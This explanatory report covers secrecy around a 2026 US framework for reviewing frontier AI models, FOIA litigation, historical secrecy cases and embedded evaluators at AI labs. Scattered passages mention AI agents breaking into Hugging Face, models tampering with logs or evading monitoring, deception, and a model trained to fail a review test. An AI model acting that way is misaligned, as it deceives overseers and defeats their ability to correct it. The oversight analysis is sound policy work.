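In 2026 the federal government gave two different reasons for withholding a seven-page document on how its agencies review the most capable AI models before release. In August a White House official treated the document as unclassified but private. By October the government was arguing that disclosing it could gravely damage national security. The dispute is the best current evidence of the harm done by secrecy about AI, although it concerns the government's own rules, not a company's secret lead in AI.

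### How the reviews became secret

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the NSA decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether an unfinished model was covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before giving early access to "trusted partners" such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public might wait longer than 30 days, because that period ends when the partners get the model.

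Trump classified the test but not the framework, and he wrote that nothing in the order authorized mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order didn't define a covered frontier model and provided no new money.

On June 5 Trump also issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which pushes national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs them to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff and to help companies protect data centers and AI technology, possibly through joint testing and research. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes that it also bans using advanced AI for unlawful surveillance. NSPM-11 may eventually create more secrets than the executive order, because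 a company that tests a model jointly with the NSA could have classified findings about its own product.

On June 12 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stopped worldwide. Before Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, some organizations regained access to Mythos 5 as trusted partners, but the government did not publish their names or its reasons for choosing them.

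The government also began to publish less about the models it tested. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models and had published findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days, in May Commerce deleted a web page section on testing agreements with three companies, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing assessments. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, links the June instruction to fears that people would misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

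Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about the reported stop on June 26. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic representative from California, asked the Commerce Department to justify it. The stop wasn't complete. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, has since listed an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and a joint evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute. Americans may now be able to read more of their government's findings about Chinese models than about American ones.

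The White House's framework for evaluating AI models was ready by August 1. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House wouldn't say what the final version contained. An official said the administration didn't have to "broadcast" things "to everyone" just because they were "unclassified". On August 4, officials went over the document with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, but didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

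The framework's scope leaked the same day. Several people who had heard about the meetings told Axios that the framework covered closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on August 4, added that "state of the art" had no clear definition.

### The lawsuit and the exemptions

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, and an agency can refuse only under one of nine exemptions. On August 7 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government, requested the framework, its legal basis and the names of the companies involved. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July to coordinate fixes for software flaws. The group sued four agencies on September 1. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), only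 the Office of the National Cyber Director had addressed the substance of the requests by then, and that office had said "limited resources" would delay its answer.

In mid-September another White House office released 132 pages. Marcus's (2026) *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* found almost nothing in them except redactions and the names of two officials who had taken part. The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month but still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

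The refusal came in a letter of October 30, with an index describing each withheld record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

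Exemption 1 applies only to information that the government has properly classified under an executive order, so a sensitive but unclassified document doesn't qualify. A judge may read the record in private, but judges usually defer to officials who give a plausible sworn account of the harm disclosure would cause.

Exemption 3 applies when another statute protects the information. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to tell federal agencies about cyber threats and defenses by keeping what they share confidential. That law plainly suits a company's report of a software flaw, but it seems a poor fit for rules the government wrote, unless they repeat something a company submitted.

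Exemption 5 protects documents within or between agencies that the government could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit, such as legal advice and discussion before a decision. Two Supreme Court rulings may weaken the government's claim to this exemption. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Court said the protection for internal discussion doesn't cover final decisions an agency treats as its working law, and officials have described the framework as complete. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Court refused to protect papers the department had exchanged with Indian tribes seeking water for themselves, and officials showed the framework to companies with a stake in its terms. The government also claims the privilege for presidential communications, which can protect final documents.

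The remaining exemption, Exemption 4, covers confidential commercial information. The government says it derived the list of trusted partners from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. This is probably its strongest claim, because a list of an AI company's best customers has obvious value to competitors.

The claim under Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The government may have classified the framework after that. The executive order on classification lets an agency classify a document even after someone has requested it, but only document by document and with a senior official's direct involvement. Or the framework may contain a few classified passages, such as the NSA's threshold. FOIA would then normally require the government to release the rest, but the October letter said that officials couldn't reasonably separate any part of the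 60 pages. The official may also have misspoken. Still, the reported handling of the framework would be unusual for a classified document. Press accounts of the August 4 meeting mention a ban on photographs but no security clearances, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials had told companies they were planning a public event to promote the framework.

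No court is known to have ruled on any of these claims. Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the case documents as of November 6.

### The government's reasons

The White House has said little in its own defense. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported two reasons for the secrecy: national security and ongoing changes to the document.

The national security argument for keeping the test itself secret is persuasive. If the NSA published a set of hacking tasks, attackers could see which techniques it took seriously and which it had overlooked. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train a model to fail the tasks. A rival state could run its own models through the test and find out how far behind it was. Publishing the names of the trusted partners would also show hackers which companies held a powerful unreleased model.

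Parts of the framework might deserve protection on similar grounds. Trump told agencies to include cybersecurity and insider-risk rules for the models they receive, and publishing those rules in detail could help someone steal a model. But the framework also has to explain how developers apply and what the government may do with their models, and those procedures reveal nothing about how to attack a computer. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the test but "no good reason to hide how the program works."

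Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) makes the same distinction. The group says it wants no classified information and isn't asking for the test or the threshold. If that is right, the government could release most of what the group wants without weakening the test.

### The critics' reasons

Critics who disagree about AI regulation in general have objected to the framework's secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, objected to a rulebook known only to tech companies, Fortune reported.

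One complaint is that nobody outside the government can check the legal basis. In the published order, Trump cites only the Constitution and laws of the United States in general. The government told Protect Democracy that the record covering its legal authority was the May 24 draft order, which includes discussions with the Justice Department's legal advisers. It withheld that draft. A purely voluntary program needs little legal authority, but a company that had watched Commerce cut off a competitor's models in ninety minutes might not feel free to refuse.

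Another complaint is favoritism. The government helps choose which organizations get early access to a powerful model, and a bank or software company left off the list can't find out why. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues on Protect Democracy's behalf that this administration has already used regulation to play companies against one another and has retaliated against AI companies that limited the use of their technology. Those claims give reason for suspicion but don't show that anyone rigged the list.

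*Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (Becker, 2026) gives the most detailed account of harm, in support of Protect Democracy's motion for quick disclosure. Becker represents part of Silicon Valley in the California Senate. He had voted for SB 813, a bill to create a state commission on AI standards and a way to designate independent evaluators of AI systems. The program would be voluntary, like the federal framework, but it developed in public, which the federal framework did not. Legislators removed a liability provision after consumer advocates objected.

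Becker described three problems:

- Legislators had to decide whether SB 813 should adopt the federal approach, add to it or depart from it, but none of them could read the federal framework.
- Federal officials had suggested that state AI laws might be preempted, so legislators were working under a threat from rules they couldn't see. Congress had declined to preempt those laws itself, and in 2025 the U.S. Senate rejected a proposed moratorium on them by 99 votes to 1.
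- His constituents asked whether the government could shut down another company's models as it had in June, and on what grounds. He couldn't fully answer them.

Becker was helping one side in a lawsuit, but his main point is easy to confirm, since no state legislator had access to the framework. He doesn't show that reading it would have changed anyone's vote. The preemption problem he raises has a partial answer, because a voluntary framework that rests only on an executive order can't displace a state law.

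### Costs shown and costs feared

Secrecy has already hindered the companies the framework was supposed to guide. Those that attended the August briefing had to work from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9. They still didn't know how to approach the government, who would review their models or exactly which models counted. One person summarized the definition of a frontier model as the government telling companies they would know one when they made it. The vague definition may just be bad drafting, but the reliance on memory is a direct result of secrecy.

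California's legislators also lost the chance to compare the two programs before the session ended. Congress similarly had no public terms of participation to consult as it faced a September 30 deadline for extending legal protections for companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE. The October 30 index lists no record described as those terms.

The public has also lost some of CAISI's assessments. This may prove a larger loss than the framework, which contains procedures, because the assessments contained an independent agency's findings about particular models.

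Axios reported that the final framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. Officials finished the framework days after OpenAI linked its own unreleased models to the Hugging Face break-in. It is unclear whether secrecy caused the omission. Outside experts would very likely have pointed it out if they had seen a draft, but the White House might have ignored them.

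Other costs are still predictions. Semafor reported a concern that companies left out of the briefing would decline to take part because they knew too little. Stan (2026) shared smaller developers' worry that secrecy favors large companies in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, and noted that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Those developers may still have a stake in the framework, which exempted open models in August, because by the next day the administration was reportedly considering whether to include them.

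Critics also fear errors that nobody catches. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same part of government sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to find mistakes. A writer at the Cato Institute, which favors limited government, worries that if a review goes wrong, people outside the process will have to take the word of the White House and the companies. Nobody has shown that the secret test has missed a dangerous model or held back a safe one, but that is only weak reassurance because secrecy makes either mistake hard to discover.

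The benefits are just as hard to prove. The government hasn't pointed to an attack that the secrecy prevented, and perhaps it couldn't do so safely. But the framework's central definition appeared in the press within a week despite the secrecy.

### Secrecy to avoid lawsuits: the radiation experiments

Older cases are easier to study than the framework because their files are now open, and historians can compare officials' stated reasons with their private ones. But they give a biased picture, because scandals tend to come out and get investigated, while a secret kept for good reasons attracts little attention when officials finally release it. Old cases can therefore show how secrecy goes wrong, but not how often it does.

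Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the atomic bomb program injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it so that they could protect workers who handled it. During the war, the doctors had a security reason to keep this work secret, because the public didn't know plutonium existed. That reason largely disappeared in August 1945, when the government revealed the bomb and its materials.

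Officials then had a different reason for secrecy. In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission ordered that no one release documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits." He wanted such documents classified as secret. In 1973 researchers examined some of the surviving patients again, still without telling them about the plutonium.

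The injections stayed secret until nearly all the patients were dead. A congressional report described them in 1986 but attracted little notice. In November 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, published the names of several patients. Two months later President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments and had agencies search their archives.

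The committee's October 1995 report identified nearly 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive material and probably did no physical harm. But the committee found that officials had sometimes kept information secret to avoid embarrassment and legal liability, and it recommended compensation where this secrecy had stopped people from pursuing a complaint. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to one survivor of the early injection experiments and the families of eleven others.

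The patients were in much the same position as the Area 51 workers, who couldn't obtain the evidence of what had hurt them. Secrecy also kept outsiders from correcting the program. An outside doctor who had known about the injections in 1947 could have asked whether the patients had consented.

The committee also examined secrets with a real military purpose. In December 1949, technicians at the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State deliberately released a large cloud of radioactive iodine, a test later known as the Green Run. The Air Force wanted to practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. Warning the neighbors might have revealed to the Soviet Union what American sensors could pick up. The neighbors learned of the release in 1986, along with much larger emissions from the plant's routine work in the 1940s. Even where the security reason was sound, secrecy exposed people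 to a risk they had no say in and couldn't avoid because they didn't know about it.

Since 1972, the rules have banned classifying information to prevent embarrassment. But an official whose agency had approved an AI model that later caused a disaster would still have a motive similar to Haywood's. No public evidence shows that embarrassment explains the secrecy about the 2026 framework. The radiation case matters for AI mainly because it shows that officials can start keeping a secret for a good reason and continue for a bad one without outsiders noticing. It is a much weaker guide to how long an AI secret would last, because the Manhattan Project's records sat in government archives, whereas AI researchers often change employers and talk to reporters.

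### Too many secrets: the Moynihan Commission

Officials can also do harm by keeping secrets out of habit. In 1994 Congress created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York. In March 1997 its members, from both parties, issued a unanimous report that described secrecy as a form of government regulation whose rules the public can't read.

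The commission published some remarkable figures:

- About two million federal officials and one million people in private industry could classify information, most of them by applying an existing label to new documents.
- In 1995 they made almost 400,000 Top Secret designations. Officials decided only 21,871 of these afresh, and the rest carried over earlier decisions.
- Government and industry spent more than $5 billion a year on protecting classified information.
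- About 1.5 billion pages more than 25 years old were still classified.

These figures measure how much the government classified, but they don't show how much of it needed to be secret. The commission quoted Rodney McDaniel, a former National Security Council official, who estimated that only 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets. This was one experienced official's guess, and nobody has audited enough files to confirm it.

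The commissioners argued that officials protect important secrets better when they have fewer of them, because people stop taking a secrecy stamp seriously when they see it on everything. By that reasoning, an agency that treats seven pages of procedure as a grave secret could make it harder to keep China from learning how a frontier model works.

Moynihan was especially interested in Venona, an Army project that decoded Soviet intelligence messages from the 1940s. The messages helped identify Klaus Fuchs and other spies. The Soviet Union knew about the project by 1949 because one of its agents worked beside the codebreakers and the Americans had briefed another, the British intelligence officer Kim Philby. The American public learned of the messages only in 1995. For over forty years Americans argued bitterly about who had spied for Moscow, while their government held much of the answer.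 Moynihan believed that officials hadn't even told President Truman, though historians dispute this.

Keeping Venona secret may still have had some value after Moscow learned of it, since Moscow didn't know exactly which messages the Americans had read. But most of the benefit was gone, while the harm at home continued. If Harris and Harris are right that Chinese spies have penetrated every leading AI laboratory, secrecy about those laboratories' progress could have the same result. If they are wrong, the comparison fails, because secrecy would still keep information from China.

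The commission's central recommendation was a law setting out what officials may classify and for how long. Congress never passed one, so a president can still change the rules without a vote.

### A secret that did its job: the Data Encryption Standard

Starting in the 1970s, the government kept an important technical secret for about sixteen years, and most of the people it affected were better off. The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) wanted an encryption method that banks and businesses could use, and IBM offered one. In 1974, while improving it, IBM's researchers discovered a powerful way to break ciphers, now known as differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies the differences between the encrypted results. In a weak cipher, patterns in those differences reveal the key.

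IBM redesigned its cipher to resist the attack. The NSA also knew about the technique, and IBM kept it secret after discussing it with the agency. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that disclosure would "weaken the competitive advantage the United States enjoyed over other countries". The government was hiding a lead in a technology, as it might now want to do with AI.

But the government published the cipher itself, first for comment in 1975 and then as the Data Encryption Standard in 1977, so anyone could study it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, quickly objected that its key was too short. They estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day by trying every possibility. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, confirmed the weakness by building a machine for less than $250,000 that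 found a key in under three days.

The attack stayed secret until two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, discovered it independently and published it in 1990. The standard held up well against it, so its users had been protected from an attack they had never heard of. Outsiders had already found the cipher's most serious flaw because the parts they needed to see were public.

The secrecy did some harm. The designers wouldn't explain certain choices, so critics suspected for years that the NSA had planted a secret weakness. A Senate committee investigated in 1978 and found no tampering. Cryptographers elsewhere built ciphers without knowing about the attack, and FEAL, which a Japanese telephone company introduced in 1987, turned out to be badly vulnerable to it.

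The case supports Chilson's distinction between the NSA's test and the rules for using it. The government could publish the framework and keep the hacking tasks and the threshold secret, just as it published the cipher and kept a method of attack secret. The comparison is less helpful for a company's hidden model, because nobody outside the company can examine a model that never leaves it, whereas cryptographers could examine the Data Encryption Standard without IBM's help.

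## Whether cleared overseers can replace public disclosure

Cryptographers found the main flaw in the Data Encryption Standard because the government had published the cipher. Nobody can examine a hidden AI model that way unless its owner or the government gives them access. A cleared overseer is an official, legislator or outside evaluator who is allowed to see secret information to check the people who hold it. If such overseers did their job well, a government could hide its lead in AI and the public would still have some reason to trust the people in charge.

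In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. The secrets they work with belong to the companies and aren't classified, but these evaluators already face most of the problems a cleared overseer would, because the company decides what they see and can redact parts of their reports.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. That is too late, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), because some of the worst risks arise while only the developer is using the model. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model and responds to warnings, which a tester can't learn from the model alone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during development, so no test of a finished model could have caught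 them.

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that the company can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplies their equipment and desks and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR may tell readers whether its findings depend heavily on something Anthropic redacted.

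OpenAI's terms are tighter, allowing it to redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms it accepted, so they are unusually clear. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on whether OpenAI's own tests catch deceptive models. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce's staff may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about such models. They can ask for more access, and will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused.

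The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because a government would most want to hide those models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model had learned to deceive its monitors, it could not tell the public.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report, so it would see the finding. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee can supposedly halt a model's release. But halting a release does little about a model that the company already uses internally.

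Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has more time. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will check whether training rewards a model for undermining its controls and whether any model has tried to do so during internal use. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

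Suppose an OpenAI engineer who isn't on the company's approved list tells an Apollo researcher that a model has been altering its logs. The researcher must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation about it, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who wanted to stay anonymous would probably say nothing, especially after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who had dealt with METR. If the engineer did speak and OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how it limited the findings. But Apollo couldn't describe the altered logs unless it found them itself.

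Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

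These are early, voluntary pilots. Mowshowitz welcomes the program for those reasons but notes that it provides less access than Sam Altman promised in September. METR's role looks stronger than Transluce's. METR will search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and will set its own priorities within that run.

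Elected officials may see less than these private evaluators. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee responsible for science and technology, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on how fast its models were improving. Anthropic declined, saying that publication could help its competitors. Byrne replied on December 4 that this was no reason to refuse his committee a confidential copy, and asked for one by December 11 (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He has a point, since Anthropic's concern was about publication. An American agency might still object to a foreign legislature having the document.

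### Auditors and examiners

In September, AI companies signed voluntary commitments known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams under the Accord by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know what the auditors must check. The pledge to work with outside evaluators may also be easy to satisfy. OpenAI presented its pilots as fulfilling the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible.

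An internal safety team can stop a bad decision before outsiders hear of it, but its members work for the people they are checking. The independent examiners proposed in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would go much further. Both that plan and Amodei's September pledge borrow from federal bank supervision, but the current arrangements are weaker than that model, since a bank can't refuse to admit federal examiners, choose them or end their visit.

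Bank examiners also keep their findings secret, partly because a published warning could start a run on the bank. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had seen many of the problems and had legal power over the bank but were slow to use it. Depositors didn't know about the warnings, so they couldn't press the examiners to act faster.

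The overseer with the strongest formal powers is the expert board in Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a secret government project to build AGI. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to show the board that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, but keeping it halted would require increasingly senior approval. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate the chance of catastrophe.

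She admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A government that believed it was in a race would then have a strong reason to appoint board members who would let it continue. Without public reports, outsiders couldn't tell whether the board was reviewing safety carefully or just complying with the government.

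| Overseer | Who chooses or can remove them | What they may tell the public | What they can do if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites them | Findings, with redactions | Publish their disagreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves the staff | Findings on released models, with redactions | Appeal to a board committee |
| Board of a secret AGI project | The government, under a law from Congress | Nothing specified | Refuse permission for the next stage |
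| Inspector general | The president or the agency's head | Unclassified reports | Tell Congress |
| Intelligence committees | Party leaders in Congress | Unclassified reports | Withhold money or change the law |
| Nuclear plant inspectors | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Safety reports, without security details | Have the commission shut the plant |

### Inspectors general and the intelligence committees

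The federal government has supervised secret programs for decades. Inspectors general audit and investigate their own agencies, including the intelligence agencies, and their staff hold the necessary clearances. The House and Senate intelligence committees, which Congress created in the late 1970s, are generally entitled to know about intelligence activities, but a president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders.

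The government can still obstruct an inspector general. The CIA's director may stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must give the congressional intelligence committees the reasons within seven days. Presidents can also dismiss most of the important inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump removed about seventeen of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September, but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

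An inspector general may still achieve a good deal when he can tell Congress only that something is being withheld. In August 2019 Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, received a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine and judged it credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the congressional intelligence committees. Atkinson couldn't share its contents, but he told the committees that it existed, and they received it within about three weeks. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020.

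METR and Apollo negotiated the right to announce that a company has withheld something, which works the same way. Their right is much weaker because they have no committee that can subpoena the missing material.

### Two cases from the NSA

In May 2011 the Justice Department told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews government surveillance in secret, that the NSA had been collecting bundles of internet messages, some of which contained wholly domestic ones. Judge John Bates had the agency examine a sample and concluded that it might be acquiring as many as 56,000 wholly domestic communications a year. On October 3 he ruled that the NSA's handling of this material violated federal law and the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. He gave the government 30 days to fix the problem or stop. The NSA adopted stricter rules, which he approved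 in November, and later deleted the older material. In July 2012 intelligence officials let Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, say publicly that the court had at least once found some collection unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The ruling stayed secret until August 2013.

Secret oversight worked here as its supporters hope, because Bates had the facts and could refuse permission. But he had the facts only because the government admitted the problem. He complained that this was the third time in less than three years that officials had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection program.

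Secret oversight did worse with the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Congress stopped the states from investigating in 2008. The same court had approved the program in 2006, and the intelligence committees knew about it. Wyden thought the government had stretched the Patriot Act far beyond its plain meaning, but he couldn't explain why in public. In May 2011, he told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they found out how the government had interpreted the act, and Congress still renewed it.

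The public learned of the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave documents to journalists. A federal review board then found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized it. Congress ended the bulk collection that year.

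Judges approved the program and most of the committee supported it, so its defenders can reply that the system did what Congress designed it to do. But the secret court had heard only the government's side, and Wyden, though cleared, had no way to persuade people who weren't allowed to know what he knew. He could have disclosed the program in a speech or hearing in Congress, where the Constitution protects members from prosecution. Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection in 1971, when he read part of the Pentagon Papers into the record of a subcommittee hearing. A senator who does that may lose access to secrets, and METR employees don't have the same protection from prosecution.

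### Nuclear plants and airlines

The nuclear power industry separates facts that would help an attacker from facts about hazards. Details of a plant's guards, alarms and other defenses are Safeguards Information, which is unclassified but restricted. Seeing it requires a background check and a need to know. Congress has told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to use only the minimum restrictions that safety and security require. A worker who sees a dangerous crack can report it to the NRC, and federal law forbids the employer to retaliate. The NRC stations at least two inspectors at each operating plant and publishes most of their safety findings.

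Inspectors on site can still miss things. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining holding back the high-pressure water. Reviews found that an NRC inspector had seen a photograph of rust-colored deposits on the lid two years earlier without recognizing what they meant. The plant's operator had also given the NRC false information about its inspections, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to settle the criminal case.

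Airlines have a similar division. Sensitive Security Information, the kind of information that the air marshal Robert MacLean revealed, covers matters such as screening procedures and marshals' schedules. Safety hazards go through other channels. Since 1976, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of dangerous events to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA has received more than two million reports. It removes identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration generally won't use a report to penalize its sender unless the report reveals a crime or an accident.

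An AI version of aviation incident reporting could let an engineer describe how a model evaded its monitoring without naming the company or saying what else the model could do. Other developers could then check their own monitors. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because only a few companies train frontier models, while thousands of planes fly every day. People also notice a plane crash even if nobody reports it, whereas a model that tampers with its logs inside a company may leave no sign outside it.

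Safety concerns are harder to separate from security secrets in AI than in nuclear power. A worker can report a corroded reactor lid without revealing where the guards stand, but a warning that a model can find flaws in most software reveals that capability.

### Clearing state officials

Federal clearances could let California or New York officials receive reports they otherwise couldn't lawfully see. Executive Order 13549, which President Obama signed in August 2010, set up a single program, run by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing classified information with state and local officials. A federal agency sponsors an official who needs access, and the official must pass a background investigation, sign a nondisclosure agreement and take training. Governors can get access without the investigation. Clearances normally go up to Secret, though an agency can sponsor someone for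 a higher level case by case.

California could seek clearances for two or three people in its Office of Emergency Services and one or two lawyers working for the attorney general. A developer with a classified contract could then send its incident report over a secure federal system instead of sending nothing. An engineer on the same contract might be able to take a warning to a state lawyer who could lawfully hear it.

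The federal government would keep most of the control over what cleared state officials could see and use. A clearance alone doesn't entitle someone to a particular secret, because the agency that holds the information must also agree that the person needs to know it. The agency can refuse to sponsor a state official or later withdraw access. Any limit on the official's clearance level matters too, since the NSA might well classify a model that breaks into foreign networks as Top Secret. A state lawyer who received a classified report couldn't show it to uncleared colleagues or use it in an ordinary lawsuit.

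Even so, a cleared state official would know that an incident had happened and could press federal officials to deal with it.

### Whether the overseers are independent enough

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) bluntly criticizes embedded evaluators, arguing that METR has too few people, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

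METR's published work partly answers the objection about capture. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, and Brinsa reports that it also thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative public description of the company's research speed-up than less than two. Captured reviewers would probably have let both points pass. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably ask it to leave, though that would be embarrassing.

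Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

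Government employment doesn't by itself stop overseers from deferring to the companies they oversee. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its examiners had missed so much before the financial crisis. In his interviews, he found examiners who deferred to the banks they supervised. To guard against this kind of deference, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. Rotation would be harder in AI because few people outside the companies understand the systems well enough to replace a departing examiner.

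Overseers may also leak secrets or have them stolen. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and has since spent more on security. A small nonprofit that holds the secrets of several AI companies is an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service.

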